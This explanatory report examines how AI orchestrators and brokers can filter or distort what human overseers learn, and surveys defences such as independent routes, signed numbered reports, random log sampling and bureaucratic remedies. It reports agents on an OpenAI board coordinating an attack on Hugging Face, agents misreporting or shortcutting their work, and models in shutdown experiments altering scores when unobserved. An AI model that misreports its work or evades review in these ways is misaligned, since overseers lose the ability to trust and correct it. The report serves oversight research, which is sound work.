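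Some of their findings are easier to confirm than others. To check whether their data were complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for each one in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts also match Hugging Face's report that it cut the attackers off on 13 July. There is no such test for an analysis agent's account of why an agent acted as it did.

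OpenAI was an intermediary too. For the investigators' first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, it supplied a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. Nobody had hidden its meaning from them, but they didn't learn until the third visit that it was an agent's name, which usually referred to a key coordinator on the board.

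OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, and it limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

The investigators in turn acted as intermediaries between OpenAI and the public, and they had their own aim of not discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

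### A coordinator on an open board

The coordinator joined the board about ten hours after another agent, the founder, set it up. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The coordinator then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on the board on 9 July, but only about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. They call these figures uncertain because the estimates combine two ways of recognising an assignment.

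Agents that accepted the coordinator's assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received a task that came from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

The coordinator was not a broker in the strict sense, because the agents it directed could also communicate without it. Any agent that found the board could read it and write to any other agent there by name. In a network that links every two agents that could reach each other this way, every agent, including the coordinator, has a betweenness of 0.

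However, agents did not necessarily read everything they could. The board had so many entries that listing them became a problem, and some agents set up personal mailboxes to avoid searching through the rest. An agent that received a task secondhand may never have looked for the coordinator's original message. Burt's point about people who could talk but pay each other little attention applies here, and the coordinator may have been close to a broker for some agents.

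The events of 11 July suggest that the original coordinator's hold on the other agents was weak. Hundreds of agents switched to attacking Hugging Face, and agents other than the coordinator took the lead in organising them. The coordinator sent some assignments for the attack but seemed to stop pursuing it when these produced no results, although its run may have ended. B's workers, by contrast, could not have switched to another coordinator.

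An open board also caused problems. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them, but at least one appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Open communication also did not correct a mistake that the agents shared. After reading the published paper on the test, they concluded that the graders would examine how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI was not doing this, but the agents planned large projects around that belief. None of them could watch the grading, so sharing information with each other did not help.

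All this concerns the coordinator's influence on other agents. It was not responsible for reporting to OpenAI's staff on the other agents' behalf, so the incident is weak evidence about how a coordinator that did would filter what people hear.

### A research tool with a lead agent

Anthropic built the Research feature in its Claude chatbot around an orchestrator. In a June 2025 account quoted by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, the company says that a lead agent plans the research and creates subagents that search at the same time. Anthropic describes search as essentially compression, in which each subagent explores one aspect of the question and condenses the most important material for the lead agent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the system also has a subagent for citations.

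The lead agent combines the findings into one answer for the user. By then, first the subagents and then the lead agent have selected what to include. Citations let the user check a statement against its source, but they do not show which sources a subagent read and left out.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a newer guide for developers, gives an example of how much information an intermediary can leave out. A customer complains that an order isn't working, and a subagent looks it up and finds more than 2,000 tokens of order details, past purchases and shipping information. The main agent needs only 50 to 100 of these, so the subagent passes on little more than the order's status and purchase date. This keeps the main agent focused on the technical problem. But if the omitted shipping information showed that the customer had received a different model, the main agent would be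 diagnosing the wrong product.

Anthropic compares a series of handoffs between agents to a "telephone game" and recommends that the agent that writes a feature also write its tests. Multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, partly because agents must summarise their results for each other. Anthropic charges developers by the token, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these drawbacks. But its guide does not measure how much handoffs reduce accuracy.

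These losses are a reason to let subagents save their full findings directly to files and give the lead agent only the file locations. The lead agent then doesn't have to copy or reword the findings, and anyone with access to the files can read what the subagents wrote.

Anthropic also recommends using a separate agent to verify the work, since a verifier can test a product without knowing how it was built. The main danger is what the company calls the "early victory problem", in which the verifier runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. Developers should therefore tell it explicitly to run every test.

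### What users can see

Even a simple question can produce a log too long to be much help. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, cites a test of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and four other agents. Researchers asked the system which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words.

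Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, and the notes they cite date from October to December 2025. They followed a team that tests how well agents such as Claude Code perform routine scientific work. The team sets the agents tasks and then examines their output and logs, rather than watching them continuously.

One task used video of fruit flies near a small light that went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across all the flies. Its figures fell within the permitted margins, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

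The fly shows a weakness in checking results without looking at the method. H's own count of the customer records has the same weakness. If W3 had copied all 12,000 of its records but skipped the integrity check, the count would still be correct even if many of the records were corrupted.

The same researcher had a quick check for another task, labeling when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so a graph of the two front legs shows at a glance whether the data make sense. But if an agent overlooks that some programming languages count from zero and others from one, it can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph may still look plausible.

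These scientists were unusually well placed to catch mistakes because their job was to test agents and they knew the right answers. An ordinary user might well have accepted the result from the single fly. Passi and Singh describe a few episodes from one laboratory to illustrate an argument, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are. The agents in these episodes also did the work themselves, so the episodes show how an agent's output can hide its own shortcuts, but not how an orchestrator reports on other agents.

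Software developers have similar difficulties. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the code afterwards. They found agent-written code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, although the analysis based on one fly would have passed that kind of test.

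### Complaints and experiences

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked at far more users in less detail. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which an agent had not carried out a task as its user expected. These posts described 6,623 separate failures.

In 17.3 per cent of the failures, the agent gave an inaccurate account, most often of its own actions. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported that it had. In only 42 failures, or 0.6 per cent, an agent exceeded its authority when delegating to subagents. Such failures may be rare, or users may seldom look at what subagents do.

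Mittal and colleagues relied on an AI intermediary themselves, using a model to read the posts. They compared its labels with those of two people on a sample of 95 posts. On average across the kinds of failure, 95 per cent of the model's labels were correct, but it found only 66 per cent of the failures the people identified. The researchers had chosen a setting that favoured avoiding false alarms over finding every failure. The comparison gave them an estimate of how much their intermediary leaves out, which most users do not have.

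In July and August 2026, they also surveyed 73 people who often used agents. Each participant read about five of the 23 kinds of failure and answered questions on them, including whether they had experienced each one.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Survey participants who had experienced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
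| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Sounding more certain than justified | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Appearing to succeed without meeting the user's real aim | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Across all 23 kinds of failure, there was almost no correlation (0.03) between how often Reddit users reported a failure and how many participants had experienced it. People seem more likely to post about an agent that runs for hours and achieves nothing than about one that flatters them.

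Participants' memories were also an unreliable guide to agents' failures. At the start of the survey, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind under study. Nobody mentioned flattery, though most of those who later read about it said they had experienced it.

Participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61. An agent's false reports about its own actions were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice. This is worrying for oversight, but unfamiliarity may explain part of the correlation. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did, so failures that few participants had experienced would tend to be rated as both more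 serious and harder to notice.

The survey was also small, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind of failure. About three quarters of the participants worked in software engineering or research, so less experienced users might notice even less.

Participants who considered misleading reports often proposed checking the agent's work by hand. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, now always reads the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

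### Misleading reports that nobody notices

These observations show that people depend on AI intermediaries, even to investigate an attack by other AI agents. The observations cannot be used to determine how often the intermediaries mislead people, because people don't report failures they haven't noticed.

Suppose two orchestrators each write 1,000 reports. One misleads its users 10 times in obvious ways, and they notice 8 of these. The other misleads them 100 times in subtle ways, and they notice 5. Anyone judging by the number of complaints would choose the second orchestrator, which misleads its users ten times as often. To estimate the true rates, somebody would have to compare a random sample of reports with the raw records, whether or not users had complained about them.

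Investigations have a similar bias because they usually begin after something has visibly gone wrong. OpenAI started a security investigation on 5 July because agents had caused an outage the day before. A summary that omits a skipped check would not trigger such an investigation.

The survey by Mittal and colleagues has the same problem, because participants could report only the failures they had noticed. The kinds of failure they rated as easier to notice also tended to be the ones more of them had experienced, with a correlation of 0.46. Only 4 of 17 participants said that an agent had appeared to succeed without meeting their real aim. This may never have happened to the other 13, or they may have accepted the agent's work without noticing, as the scientists at first accepted the analysis based on one fly.

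## Network designs that reduce the broker's leverage

An overseer who doubts a broker's report can get the same information by another route or check the report against the raw record. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out how many routes are enough when there is a known limit on the number of faulty intermediaries.

### Counting independent routes

Two routes are independent if they share no intermediary. In 1927 the mathematician Karl Menger proved that if two parties have no direct link, the largest number of independent routes between them equals the smallest number of other parties whose removal would disconnect them.

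In the network of H, B and four workers, removing B cuts W3 off from H, so there is only one independent route between W3 and H. Linking all the workers to each other creates many more paths from W3 to H, but they all still pass through B, so the number of independent routes stays at one. If W1 also gets a direct line to H, the number rises to two.

If at most *f* of the relays between W3 and H are faulty, and a faulty relay can only drop messages, then *f* + 1 independent routes are enough for a message to get through, because at least one route has no faulty relay. In lecture slides, Desmedt traces this problem back to the First World War, when the cable ship *Telconia* lifted Germany's overseas telegraph cables from the bed of the North Sea, which stopped messages but did not change them.

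A relay that can also rewrite messages does more damage. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, lets a faulty relay do anything it likes, including sending different versions to different parties. Reliable delivery then takes 2*f* + 1 independent routes. For one faulty relay that means three, so the example network needs two more relays, C and D:

```
          H
        / | \
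       B  C  D
        \ | /
          W3
```

W3 sends the same report through relays B, C and D: 340 records failed, the integrity check did not run, and the switch should wait. B changes this to "a few records need a retry", while C and D pass it on unchanged. H receives W3's version twice and B's version once, and goes with the majority without needing to know beforehand which relay is faulty.

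With only B and C, H receives one alarming report and one mild one. Either B has softened the report or C has exaggerated it, and H can't tell which. Dolev calls the faulty relay in a network like this a "filter" and points out that knowing one of the two is faulty does not help. Under the theorem, this is a failure because H has not recovered the message. In practice, the contradiction still gives H enough reason to postpone the switch and open W3's log.

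*Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited* (Desmedt and Wang, 2018) cites a proof by Franklin and Wright that writing back and forth over the same two routes does not guarantee a correct answer. For a yes-or-no message, no procedure can guarantee that H gets the right answer more than three times in four, and with many possible messages the limit falls towards one half. The result by Laclau and co-authors, in which two paths are enough, must therefore rest on assumptions that this setting lacks.

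Desmedt and Wang also show that the third route can carry messages from H to the worker instead. In a simplified version of their method, W3 sends its report through B and C only. If the two versions differ, the one faulty relay must be B or C, so D is sound. H uses D to send W3 both versions and a secret key. W3 sees which relay altered the report and sends it again through the other one, with a check code computed from the key. B has never seen the key, so it could fake the code only by a lucky guess. An organisation that cannot afford a third reporting channel could get much of the benefit by giving H a private way to question workers.

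These examples assume that H knows the planned routes. If agents choose their own recipients, H may receive ten copies of a message by unplanned paths. In Dolev's solution, each relay adds the name of the neighbour that sent it the message. A faulty relay can leave its own name off, but the next sound relay will add it. H accepts a message only if *f* + 1 copies agree and no two of them share a relay, so ten copies that all came through B count as one.

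### Signatures and numbered reports

A digital signature is a code that W3 computes from its message and a secret key. Anyone can verify the code, and any change to the message makes it invalid. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that signatures make the task much easier. H needs only one intact copy with a valid signature rather than a majority, so *f* + 1 routes are enough.

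| What faulty relays can do | Independent routes needed | With one faulty relay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop messages | *f* + 1 | 2 |
| Drop or rewrite unsigned messages | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Drop or rewrite signed messages | *f* + 1 | 2 |

Signatures work better for relays that copy messages than for brokers that summarise them. W3's signature covers only the exact text W3 signed, not B's summary of it, so the original has to accompany the summary and somebody has to read both. To reduce this work, W3 can sign one line, such as "340 of 12,000 failed, integrity check not run, recommend waiting", which B must include word for word.

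The arrangement also depends on who holds the signing keys. If B starts W3 and supplies all its files, B may be able to sign in W3's name, so the company's own software should issue the keys. H's software must also check the signatures, which at least one agent on the OpenAI message board apparently failed to do.

B can still drop a signed report. Lamport and colleagues note that nothing can guarantee delivery if every route runs through traitors, and in the original network the only route runs through B. Numbering the reports at least lets H detect a loss. If reports 6 and 8 arrive, H knows that 7 is missing.

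A missing final report leaves no gap in the numbering, so workers also need to report on a schedule. If W3 must report every half hour, even when nothing has changed, H will notice if the 5.30 report doesn't arrive. Lamport and colleagues similarly have a general with no order to pass on send a message saying so. Including the date and the job in the signed text prevents B from passing off yesterday's all-clear as today's.

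Numbering works only if H acts on the gaps. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, 100 of them faulty, B could suppress about 47 fault reports because H couldn't tell whether a missing report meant a sound task or a suppressed fault. Suppose every task now produces a signed report, faulty or not. B could restore that uncertainty by also dropping the 900 good reports, leaving H with the same 5 per cent risk on each unreported task. But if H stops every task whose report is missing, B gains nothing by dropping a fault report, and H's loss falls from 1,000 to 100, the same as with an honest B. If 1 per cent of reports go missing by accident, H also stops about nine sound tasks, which adds about nine to the loss.

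Signatures also help when several overseers have to act together. Suppose B tells H to switch databases and tells H's colleague J to wait. When H and J compare notes, H cannot be sure whether B gave two different reports or J has misquoted B. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proves that parties without signatures can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of them are faulty and the number of faulty parties is less than half the network's connectivity (the smallest number of parties whose removal splits it). A group of three, such as B, H and J, therefore cannot tolerate even one faulty party. If B has to sign its reports, J can show H the one that recommends waiting, and both can see that B contradicted itself.

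None of this helps if W3's own report is false. If W3 wrongly claims to have run the integrity check, three sound relays will all deliver that false claim accurately. Lamport and colleagues describe the same limit for a faulty sensor, where their method ensures only that every processor uses the same reading. They recommend several sensors for important inputs, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. For H, the equivalent is a log that the company's software writes whenever W3 uses a tool, or a fresh integrity check that H runs without W3.

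### Reading some of the raw records

H can bypass B altogether by reading a random sample of the agents' logs. If H reads each record with probability *p*, and B has suppressed faults in *n* different records, then

```
chance of reading at least one of them  =  1 − (1 − p)^n
```

| Faults suppressed | H reads 5% of records | H reads 5% but recognises only half the faults | H reads 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
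| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 99% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% | almost 100% |

A small sample can therefore expose a broker that regularly suppresses faults. A 5 per cent sample would have a 91 per cent chance of catching the B that dropped 47 fault reports. Where reading everything would take 40 people, two could read that sample.

The same sample is unlikely to catch a single omission. If B hides only W3's skipped check, H has a 5 per cent chance of reading the right log. It makes sense for H to sample routine work but read every record behind an irreversible decision, such as the switch to the new database.

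Finding no suppressed faults in a sample is also only limited evidence that B suppressed none. If B had suppressed 58 faults, a 5 per cent sample would still miss all of them about one time in 20.

The arithmetic assumes that H chooses the sample and that B can't predict it. H should choose after B has reported, since some models in the shutdown experiments graded accurately when told about a review and altered scores otherwise. H also needs a complete list of records, because H can't sample a log that H doesn't know exists.

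The records must be genuine. If B stores the logs and can edit them, reading more of them may only make H more confident in a false account. Even a genuine record doesn't help a reader who fails to recognise the fault in it, as the scientists' first reaction to the fruit-fly analysis showed. Handing the sample to an AI analyst saves time, but the investigators at OpenAI who did this ended up taking much of the analysis on trust.

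Finally, the formula holds only if each suppressed fault is in a separate record with its own chance of selection. If all 20 are in one log, H's chance of reading any of them falls from 64 per cent to 5 per cent.

### Remedies from bureaucracies

Large organisations had distorted reports long before they had AI agents. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) assumes that officials act from self-interest at least part of the time. It proposes that they distort both the information they send up and the orders they pass down, and that these distortions often accumulate from level to level. People at the top may get a picture that is too cheerful and too close to what they already believed. Downs argues that they need duplicate channels and ways around the middle levels, even though these look wasteful, to find out how much the official channel distorts.

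The fuller account, by Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, includes four remedies, each of which has a counterpart in the design of AI systems.

| Downs's remedy | Possible AI design | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping channels | A second intermediary with its own access to the workers | May make the same errors as the first |
| Bypassing levels | Direct access to records, or a worker's own line to the overseer | Takes the overseer's time |
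| Discounting known bias | Planted faults, or rotation of intermediaries, to measure the slant | Cannot restore what a report left out |
| Messages that are hard to distort | Fixed forms, signed and numbered | Has no space for a problem nobody foresaw |

Giving H direct access to records is the simplest way to bypass the broker, and some products already offer it. But it helps only if H looks at them. If workers have their own line to H, W3 can raise the alarm before H suspects anything. The test in which Zhou and colleagues removed messages supports this design, since a direct link from the worker to the deciding agent rescued many runs. But the deciding agent in that test was another AI, which did not get tired of reading messages as a human might.

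Downs hypothesised that requests for a free service always rise to exhaust the provider's capacity, and that the provider then discourages them with delays and lengthy forms. The same could happen if workers have a free direct line to the human overseer. If 20 agents each send three alerts an hour and each alert takes five minutes to read, reading them requires five full-time people. The company could ration alerts, for instance by allowing one per job and only for a failed check, a blocked task or an order that the worker thinks is unauthorised. The company should write this rule into the workers' instructions itself, because a broker that writes all of a worker's instructions can tell the worker not to use the line.

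Another design uses separate agents to assign work and report on it. B would assign the copying, and a reporter, R, would read the workers' logs and write to H. H would no longer depend on B to describe B's mistakes, and R would have no plan of its own to defend, which removes a possible motive for distortion. But if only R reports, it has as much control over what H hears as B had. H gains a second route only if B or the workers can still report.

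Rotating brokers lets the company compare them. Suppose it assigns 1,000 similar tasks at random to two brokers, 500 each, and one reports 50 faults while the other reports 27. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance, so one broker is probably suppressing faults or the other is inventing them, and reading a few logs should show which. The comparison won't reveal a bias that both brokers share. Rotation also limits how much history a broker has with any one worker, which may matter because models in the shutdown experiments did more for agents they had cooperated with.

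Once H knows B's slant, H can correct for it. If tests with planted faults show that B typically reports half the actual number of failures, H can double B's figures. This works for understatement but not for omission, because doubling a report of zero failures still gives zero.

A fixed form gives B less room to soften anything. W3's form might have boxes for records attempted (12,000), records copied (11,660), checks not run (integrity) and advice (wait). Ordinary software can move these entries from W3's report to H's screen without any model rewording them, and B could then add its summary underneath. The form would have caught the problem in this example because it included a box for skipped checks. If W3 instead noticed that the new database was sending customers' addresses to the wrong department, it would need to describe this as free text in a box for anything else, and B's choice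 of words would matter again.

Downs presented the 1964 claims as hypotheses about officials who want power, income, security or the success of a policy, but not all of the remedies depend on those motives. Overlapping channels and fixed forms also protect human overseers from a broker that merely loses details.

### Two copies of one model

The case for a second intermediary rests on its making different mistakes. Suppose each of two brokers misses a share *m* of important faults, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Then

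```
share of faults that both miss  =  m²  +  r × m × (1 − m)
```

If two brokers each miss 10 per cent of faults and their errors are independent, 1 per cent of faults get past both, so the second broker catches nine tenths of what the first misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent get past both, and the second broker catches a little under half of what the first misses. If their errors are identical, the full 10 per cent get past both, and the second broker provides only false reassurance.

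Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying the second broker from another supplier is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't make its errors independent of the first broker's.

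*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity by how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. So H's second broker should differ from the workers as well as from B.

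Both papers are mostly about test questions and grading, not reports to an overseer, so their figures can't be used as values for *r*. More recent evidence from actual oversight is only anecdotal. At OpenAI in 2026, a second analysis agent running the same model reviewed the first agent's biased account and made the bias worse.

A company can estimate *r* for its own brokers by planting faults and counting how many both brokers miss. If B and C each miss 20 of 200 planted faults and their errors are independent, they should have about two misses in common. Having 11 in common corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The company should run this test before counting C as a separate route.

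Shared errors also affect the theorem about three routes. Lamport and colleagues had physical failures in mind, such as a broken chip or a computing site destroyed in a nuclear attack, and even identical machines can fail this way at different times. But three copies of one AI model may all drop the same sentence from the same report. In that case *f* is three, not one, and the majority is wrong. The same is true if one supplier's update changes all three, or if all three read W3's work through the same faulty software.

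Economic models suggest that a second informant helps most when its aims oppose the first one's, but describing a model as a critic in its instructions doesn't guarantee that it will have opposing aims. Giving C direct access to W3's log, as well as B's summary, is more dependable.

### Three published proposals

Recent proposals for managing AI agents include many of these designs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as tasks, so it calls for clear roles, limits and ways of establishing trust, including in long chains of agents. For B, this would mean a written limit on what it may order the workers to do in H's name. This limit would help W3 question an order to delete the old records, but it would not by itself give H another source of information.

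*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on systems outside the agents. It compares training an agent to behave well to training drivers, and outside systems to traffic lights and speed cameras. The systems it covers include IDs for individual agents, certificates of what an agent can do, channels for reporting incidents, "oversight layers" that let people intervene, and rollbacks that undo an agent's actions.

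An ID could show H which worker produced a report, although Chan and colleagues warn that anyone can remove identity information attached as ordinary metadata. Unverified IDs can also do harm. Mao and colleagues found that false labels led orchestrators to act on risky responses.

Rollbacks reduce the damage a misleading report can do, though they don't improve the report itself. If H is misled about 340 records but can restore the old database the next morning, H loses a night's work, whereas if the company has already deleted that database, the records may be lost for good. Chan and colleagues point out that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if only one organisation adopts them, while IDs need other organisations to recognise them. A company with a small budget could start with oversight layers and rollbacks.

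Reid and colleagues ask who can act, and distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. When H's company runs B and all the workers, it can open the logs or add a relay whenever it likes. If W3 belongs to a supplier, the company needs the supplier's agreement, so the contract has to require signed reports and include a right to inspect records. On the open internet, H may have no one to make such an agreement with.

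Reid and colleagues also caution that some oversight techniques rely on features of current models that may not last, and they discuss messages between agents drifting into forms that people can't read. If that happened, random checks would be among the first safeguards to fail, because they require a reader who understands the record.

All three are frameworks for thinking about designs, not trials of them. The evidence for individual parts comes from elsewhere and varies in kind:

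| Design | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Independent routes and signatures | Mathematical proof, given a limit on the number of faulty relays |
| Random checks | Arithmetic, given a genuine record and a competent reader |
| Direct link from a worker to the decider | Experiments in which the decider was an AI agent |
| Hiding model labels from the orchestrator | Experiments on which worker the orchestrator followed |
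| Second intermediary | Indirect, from tests of whether models make the same errors |
| Separate assigning and reporting, rotation, rationed alerts | Reasoning from organisations and from related experiments |

A direct test would give human overseers the same faulty project under two or three of these networks and count the faults they catch in an hour. The test needs a time limit because a design that helps overseers catch more faults by tripling how much they read may lead them to catch fewer when they run out of time.

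### What extra routes cost

Three routes triple the number of reports. If the reports are on fixed forms, software can do most of the comparing and show H only the disagreements. Comparing three free-text summaries needs a person or another AI system, and an AI system doing this would become a broker between H and the three brokers. This is an example of another of Downs's laws, that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another.

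Extra routes can also cause delay. Suppose each of the three relays has a 90 per cent chance of delivering its copy by 6 p.m. All three copies arrive on time on only 73 per cent of days. But H can act on two matching copies, because if at most one relay is faulty, at least one of the two came from a sound relay. If all the relays are sound, at least two copies arrive on time on 97 per cent of days. If one relay is rewriting reports, H needs the copies from both of the others, which arrive on time on 81 per cent of days.

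Each additional relay is another place where customers' data can leak. Desmedt and Wang's protocols address this by splitting a message so that no one relay can read it. To send the number 340, for example, W3 could pick a random number, 871, send it through B, and send −531 through C. H adds the two, and neither relay learns the total. This works for delivery but not for brokering, because B cannot summarise or assess a message it can't read. Raw records also put privacy at risk, since a fuller log is more useful to H but is likely to contain more personal information. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold sensitive identity information. This protects privacy, but H must then depend on the honesty of another party.

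New links can spread faults as well as warnings. Cheating spread between agents that could see each other's work, and in some experiments a hub that compared answers contained errors better than a looser network did. These results are a reason to add links from the workers to H before adding links among the workers. Links to H directly reduce H's dependence on B, and a worker can use one to alert H without teaching its habits to the other workers. Friebel and Raith's argument for a closed chain of command is a weak objection to this unless B chooses its own workers and has some reason to fear that one will replace it.

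The largest burden these designs impose is probably on human attention, and overseers may have reason to leave the checking to each other. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models people who choose between relying on an AI system and verifying its work. Delegating can make sense for each person, but without shared norms or rules, their choices can add up to a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone ends up with lower standards than they would have preferred. The model is theoretical, but the same problem could plausibly arise with a broker that many teams share.

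Suppose ten teams in a company use the same broker. Checking its reports properly takes one team two hours a week, and what that team finds saves each of the ten teams half an hour. This saves the company five hours in total, but the team that checks spends two hours to save itself half an hour, so no team has a reason to start. The company would have to assign the checking to somebody and give them two hours a week to do it.
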